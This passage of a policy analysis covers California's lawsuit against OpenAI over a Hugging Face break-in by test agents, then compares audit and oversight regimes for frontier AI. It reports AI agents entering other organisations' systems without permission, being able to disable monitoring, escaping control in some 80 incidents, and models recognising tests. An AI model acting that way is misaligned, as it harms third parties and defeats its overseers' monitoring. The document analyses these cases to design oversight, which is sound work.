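- Under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.
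- Under the law of public nuisance, which deals with harm to a community or a large number of people, it alleges that unsafe training and testing put businesses, public institutions and internet users at risk.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

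The state writes in its complaint that OpenAI itself reported more than 80 cases to Bonta's office in which the company lost control of agents during tests. The state says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face one of "80 known incidents", but some of the others may have been minor, and nobody has published a list of them. Readers also can't tell from the number whether OpenAI is less safe than its rivals, which may have counted differently or not at all.

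Even so, neither OpenAI's publications nor the METR and Redwood investigation had made this number public. OpenAI gave it to an office that had subpoenaed the company that autumn. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have looked for it, because other incidents were outside their scope.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he cited the company's detailed technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their systems broke into places they shouldn't have, which supports his point about other labs. But that point doesn't answer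 the more specific allegation, reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

OpenAI conceded in its shorter account of 26 August that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, although the technical report published the same day says only that they "could have". The state would have to prove its much stronger claim that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

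Fines alone are unlikely to change much. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, though it might count violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company far more.

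The lawsuit could also lead other developers to decide that it is safer to publish less. NPR reports that the state drew partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the Associated Press notes that the complaint cites the company's October report that its agents could disable monitoring. The state could reduce this risk by focusing on the statements it considers misleading and the questions it says OpenAI wouldn't answer, rather than on incidents the company disclosed voluntarily.

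## Judging an oversight regime by removing one check at a time

An overseer can approve every check in a regime and still miss a gap between two of them. For example, the auditor may be competent and the authority may have the power to stop a model, but that power is little use if the developer can withhold the auditor's report. One way to find such gaps is to trace each hazard through the whole regime, then imagine removing one check at a time and ask whether anyone able to act would still learn of the danger.

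### How to do it

The overseer starts with the hazards rather than the checks, and for each one she writes down who produces the evidence, who verifies it, and who receives it and has the power to act on it. "The company" is too vague an answer, because a monitoring team and its managers may know different things, as they did at OpenAI in July. She should also name the law or company rule that gives the recipient this power. If she can't, she has found a gap before removing any check.

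| Hazard | Who produces the evidence | Who verifies it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in an unreleased model | The developer's test team | An assessor with the unrestricted model | Managers; an authority that can restrict internal use |
| Misuse of a released model | The monitoring team, outside researchers, victims | An assessor, or anyone who can repeat the misuse | Managers; police; an authority that can order a repair |
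| Unauthorised agent activity | The monitoring team, victims | An assessor who compares logs with records of computing power | On-call staff who can stop the agents; an authority that can warn others |
| Overstated safeguard | The team that tested the safeguard | An assessor who attacks the version in use | An authority that can punish false statements; customers |
| Suppressed finding | The staff who ran the test | An assessor or investigator with the original records | Directors; an authority that can demand documents |

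Next, she crosses out one check and traces each hazard again. The check is indispensable if nobody else could give the warning in time. She then restores the check and crosses out the next one.

Removing checks one at a time can make each look less valuable than it is. Suppose an auditor would find a suppressed test result 50% of the time, and an employee would independently report it 40% of the time. Together they expose it 70% of the time. Removing the auditor lowers that rate by 30 points and removing the employee lowers it by 20, so each looks fairly dispensable. Removing both lowers it by 70 points. The overseer should therefore also remove, together, any two checks that seem to replace each other.

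A reviewer should also look for common-cause failures by naming a single fault, such as missing logs, and crossing out every check it would disable. The exercise can't measure deterrence, though. A company may behave well because it expects an audit, so the audit may be useful even if it never finds a problem.

### What each removal costs

The next table generously assumes that auditors can read internal records, an authority can stop internal use of a model, and the law protects people who report problems.

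| Hazard | Internal tests and monitoring | Outside audit | Report to an authority | Public report | Reports from staff and outside researchers | Fault that could defeat several checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability in an unreleased model | Indispensable: few others have the model | Replaceable by government testers with the same access | Indispensable if managers won't act | Replaceable by the report to the authority | Replaceable by an auditor who sees the results | The model recognises tests, so everyone underestimates it |
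| Misuse of a released model | Partly replaceable: researchers can find weak safeguards, but only the company sees how customers use the model | Replaceable by outside researchers | Indispensable for details too dangerous to publish | Partly replaceable: an authority can warn only the people it knows are at risk | Replaceable by an auditor who attacks the safeguards | Everyone tries the same known attacks and misses a new one |
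| Unauthorised agent activity | Indispensable: victims usually notice too late | Replaceable by an internal audit unit with the same records | Indispensable if the company doesn't warn those at risk | Replaceable by direct notice to those at risk | Replaceable by an auditor who reads past alerts | Logs are missing, so monitors and auditors both see nothing |
| Overstated safeguard | Replaceable by the auditor's own attacks | Indispensable for internal safeguards | Replaceable by a public correction, if customers react | Indispensable: outsiders can't challenge a claim they haven't seen | Replaceable by an auditor | The version under test differs from the one in use |
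| Suppressed finding | Indispensable: the test records are the evidence | Replaceable by an employee who comes forward | Indispensable if directors won't act | Replaceable by the report to the authority | Replaceable by an auditor who sees all the records | The company deletes the records |

Internal evidence and a report to an authority are indispensable most often. Outside audit is indispensable in only one row. In the others, its replacements are government testers with deep access, a strong internal audit unit, and employees willing to risk their jobs, but few regimes have all three. When these are missing, audit becomes indispensable in more rows, so the overseer has to fill in the table again for each regime.

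### Five regimes compared

| Regime | Legal force | Outside audit | Who must receive the auditor's full report | Main missing link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | None; voluntary | An auditor or evaluator checks that controls work | A committee of the company's own board | An outside recipient with power to act |
| California: SB 53, with the SB 813 and AB 1405 proposals | SB 53 in force | No duty under SB 53; the two bills concern certification and auditors' conduct | Nobody | A verifier |
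| Illinois: SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Yearly audit of compliance | The developer | Delivery of the full report to the state |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | Act binding; Code voluntary | Outside evaluators test models, with exceptions | The AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow | An audit of the company's conduct |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yearly compliance audit; licensed verifiers for the largest developers | The Commerce Department | Power to compel repairs before danger is imminent |

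Suppose a developer promises in its published safety framework to monitor every AI agent it uses internally, but its monitor covers only 80% of them.

The White House accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), describes four layers of oversight. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems. In the example, the auditor could discover the gap and tell the committee. If the committee decided to wait until after the next release to fix it, the company would not have to tell anyone outside it.

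If the committee is unwilling to act, the other three layers achieve nothing. The accord names no authority to receive the auditor's findings and no penalty for ignoring them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". The accord also sets no common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so a company could keep its promise with a very shallow audit.

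The accord does have one advantage over most of the laws. It expressly covers training, and the companies promise to ensure that their models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The accord also says it may make sense to write these steps into law later, which would at least make it illegal to break the promise.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties and to publish how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer can comply by truthfully saying that none did. The law prohibits materially false statements about how a developer follows its framework, so the company in the example might be breaking it. But the state would probably learn of the gap only from an employee, an incident or its own investigation.

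Two other California bills deal with outside certifiers and auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Neither bill would have required developers to hire an auditor. A register could still help if a later law made audits compulsory, because officials would have a list of auditors and somewhere to send complaints about them.

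Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 into law as *Public Act 104-0538* on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that earlier proposals for compulsory audits in California and New York did not make it into law.

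The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, sets out the audit in detail. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier AI safety, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. It must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, though it may forbid the auditor to copy or remove them. The auditor's report covers the developer's internal controls as well as its compliance.

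An auditor who compared the monitor with the framework would report the missing 20%. Within 30 days, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted report, and send the redacted report to the state. Officials who asked for access would still see only the redacted version. A separate clause keeps any unredacted reports the state holds out of public records, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some, although the audit section gives officials no right to them.

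If the company had promised in its framework to monitor only 80% of agents, the same auditor would find that it had complied, because the bill doesn't require anyone to judge whether the promise was good enough.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model on the European market or recall it. Providers who sign the Code of Practice agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search finds no suitable evaluator. The Model Report they send to the AI Office should include the evaluators' reports where confidentiality agreements permit.

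These evaluators mainly test models, so they might never examine how many of the company's own agents the monitor covers. The Commission could ask about this, but it would need a reason to. Its power to restrict or recall models on the market is also less useful against a model that only the company uses. Europe has a stronger recipient for the company's reports than the American states do, but it would benefit from an auditor who reads the company's records.

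### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would come closest to connecting internal testing, outside audits and public reporting. A bipartisan group introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, seeking one national standard instead of a patchwork of state laws (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September it was pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). OpenAI supports the bill's provision for independent audits, the first time the company has backed such a federal requirement (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

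The bill would require two kinds of outside check. Large developers, which over three years have revenue above $50 million and spend at least $1 billion on AI development, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and repairs are adequate, including for internal use.

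To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit its methods, its staff's qualifications and its plan for keeping up with the technology, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. A new under secretary of commerce could revoke the licence if the verifier strayed from its plan, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough. A verifier could keep its licence after such a failure by showing that it had found the weakness and recommended a suitable repair, and that the developer had not made it.

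King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises licensing because Congress wouldn't have to write detailed technical standards into law. But developers would choose their own verifiers and might prefer lenient ones. The bill counters this by threatening loss of the licence and by letting the under secretary order a new assessment to try to reproduce an earlier finding. The rule on failed models may cause a different problem, since a verifier could protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, leaving officials to work out which of 60 recommendations matter.

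In the monitoring example, the verifier would send its report to Commerce and the developer simultaneously at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. A redacted version would have to be published, and Commerce could review redactions that officials considered too broad. Because the developer had also broken its own framework, the government could seek up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

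The weaker framework, which promised to monitor only 80% of agents, would be harder to deal with. The verifier could call it inadequate, but the bill doesn't place a general duty on companies to carry out the verifier's recommendations. Commerce could set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might cover the problem. If they didn't, the department's strongest power would apply only when a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The verifier would then have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verifier model and supports the bill, also wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps earlier.

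The bill's safety standard may also be too permissive. It treats risk reduction as acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. Its expected damage is $10 billion, so it passes on a simple calculation, although most people who would bear the damage might reject that trade-off. The standard also leaves each verifier to estimate the benefits, and developers are likely to be most persuasive on that subject.

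It is unclear how much testing a verifier would do. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece by a member of Fathom's staff, calls verification "an independent crash test of the products themselves". The bill requires verifiers to judge the framework, governance, monitoring and repairs, but leaves the methods to each verifier's plan and to later regulations. A verifier could fulfil a weak plan largely by reading documents.

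Two other clauses would remove checks that now exist or might exist. The introduced bill also has no section on whistleblowers, although the June draft it developed from, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), listed one. An employee could still report a serious incident confidentially through the channel open to the public, but would gain no new protection against dismissal.

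The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency, outside audit and incident reporting. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, this clause targets laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and SB 315. The clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first verifier with room for a client, so it would never begin if none qualified. If courts read the clause as its sponsors do, state duties could disappear months before federal ones replaced them. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal equivalent applied.

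### Is publication enough?

Some people would rely on transparency alone. It doesn't require scarce auditors, and it lets the public judge a company without trusting a regulator. Outsiders can challenge what a developer publishes, and prosecutors can pursue false statements. Transparency works fairly well for safeguards on public products, because researchers can test the developer's claims themselves.

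It works badly for hazards inside the company. A reader could not tell from the framework that the monitor covers only 80% of agents. The same opinion piece in the Washington Examiner says that state transparency laws leave developers "grading their own homework". Its author belongs to an organisation that promotes verifiers, but the description fits this example.

Others would keep outside audits but drop public reporting. Companies may share more with an auditor if they know none of it will be published, and an authority can act on details that would help an attacker if published. For an unreleased model, a full confidential report to an authority with power over internal use is more useful than a public summary.

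That argument depends on who receives the report. Under the accord, the confidential report goes to the board of the company that made the mistake. Even a regulator with the power to act may be overworked or under political pressure, and if it ignores a confidential warning, nobody outside will know about the warning. A short public notice that the auditor found a serious weakness, followed by another on whether the company repaired it, would expose inaction without revealing what the weakness was. The full report should still go only to the authority.

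### Could government testers or lawsuits replace auditors?

Government testers have no client to lose, can use classified information about threats, and work for the institution that can stop a release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed mandatory evaluation by the Department of Energy, with steep daily fines and no release for developers that don't comply, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Such testers could replace a private assessor for measuring a dangerous capability, and might do better.

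But a test before release wouldn't reveal a suppressed result or a gap in monitoring. To find those, the government would need inspectors who read internal records and interview staff throughout the year. It could hire them, but it would be competing for the same few specialists, and the inspectors would answer to an administration that may want faster releases. Trump's executive order of June 2026 sets a review period of 30 days, down from 90 in a draft that he delayed after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Thirty days include about 21 working days, and evaluators often need 20 for one round of tests, which leaves no time to test a repair. If only the government tests models, nobody outside it can show that the review was too short.

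Liability appeals to people who doubt that regulators or auditors can keep up. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest way to prevent it, and nobody needs to write technical rules. Insurers could add pressure by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them until they accept an audit.

Liability gives a developer too little reason to prevent harms that exceed its assets. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend $3 billion on a precaution that would eliminate the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $10 billion in expected damage. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the limit of the policy. American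 nuclear plants must carry insurance, and federal inspectors still work at each of them.

Lawsuits also need evidence, which usually comes from the company's logs, an auditor or an employee. Liability can therefore strengthen the other checks but can't easily replace them. Some proposals would weaken liability in return for more auditing. The original SB 813 would have protected certified developers from some claims, so a careless certifier could have left people exposed to a less safe model and, if it harmed them, with less chance of compensation. The FRONTIER Act would protect the verifiers instead. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct with clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, since one claim could bankrupt any verifier and few would enter the market unprotected. But the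 Act's protection would make the government's power to revoke a licence the main penalty for a negligent assessment.

### When another check makes things worse

The objection that checks cost too much money is weak. A developer that just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending test for a large developer spends $1 billion over three years. Three yearly audits at $600,000 each, the upper estimate for the most limited kind, would cost 0.18% of that. Staff time and delays would add to this, and deeper audits cost more, but the largest developers can afford them.

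Security is a better reason for caution, as METR's stolen access key and the July incidents in outside cyber tests showed. If each of five organisations has an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one is about 4.9%.

An extra check can also create false confidence. Three auditors who rely on the same incomplete logs will find little more than one would, but managers may treat three favourable reports as a reason to cut their own monitoring. If a check repeats another's work and misses the same problems, an overseer should drop it or give it different work. For example, one of the three auditors could stop reading logs and search records of computing power use for agents that the logs omit.

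### What to build first

A regulator with a small budget can't build everything in the table at once. The order below favours checks that the others depend on and that need few specialists.

1. **Records, minimum testing and a recipient.** Developers should log what their models do, test for named dangers, and report serious findings to an office that can stop internal use. Most rows of the table fail without this. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, warns that without records made at the time and truly independent verification, oversight begins too late.
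2. **Protection for people who report.** This needs a law and a few officials rather than a new profession. Until auditors arrive, employees are the main way to learn of a suppressed finding.
3. **Published frameworks, with a ban on false statements.** These give employees and future auditors promises to compare with what the company does.
4. **Compliance audits of the largest developers, with the full report going to the authority.** An auditor could begin with a random sample of claims. Illinois is waiting until 2028, which MultiState sees as time to build auditing capacity.
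5. **Licensed verifiers who judge whether a framework is good enough.** This requires the most expertise and a standard that officials can defend, so it comes last.

Two findings should move auditors up to second place in this order. The regulator could ask developers to let someone plant harmless violations in their systems. If the monitors missed most of them, the reports in the first step would omit most real incidents too. Auditors should also move up if audits elsewhere kept uncovering results that employees had known about but not reported, because that would show that legal protection wasn't enough to make them speak.

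If the authority received good warnings and rarely acted, the regulator should publish short notices of unresolved findings before paying for better evidence. If repeat audits often contradicted the first auditor, auditors should be licensed before any law makes more companies hire one. The FRONTIER Act would supply some of the evidence about capacity by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on how many verifiers have licences, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. If the regulator learned that several qualified verifiers were waiting for clients, it could move to the fifth step much sooner.
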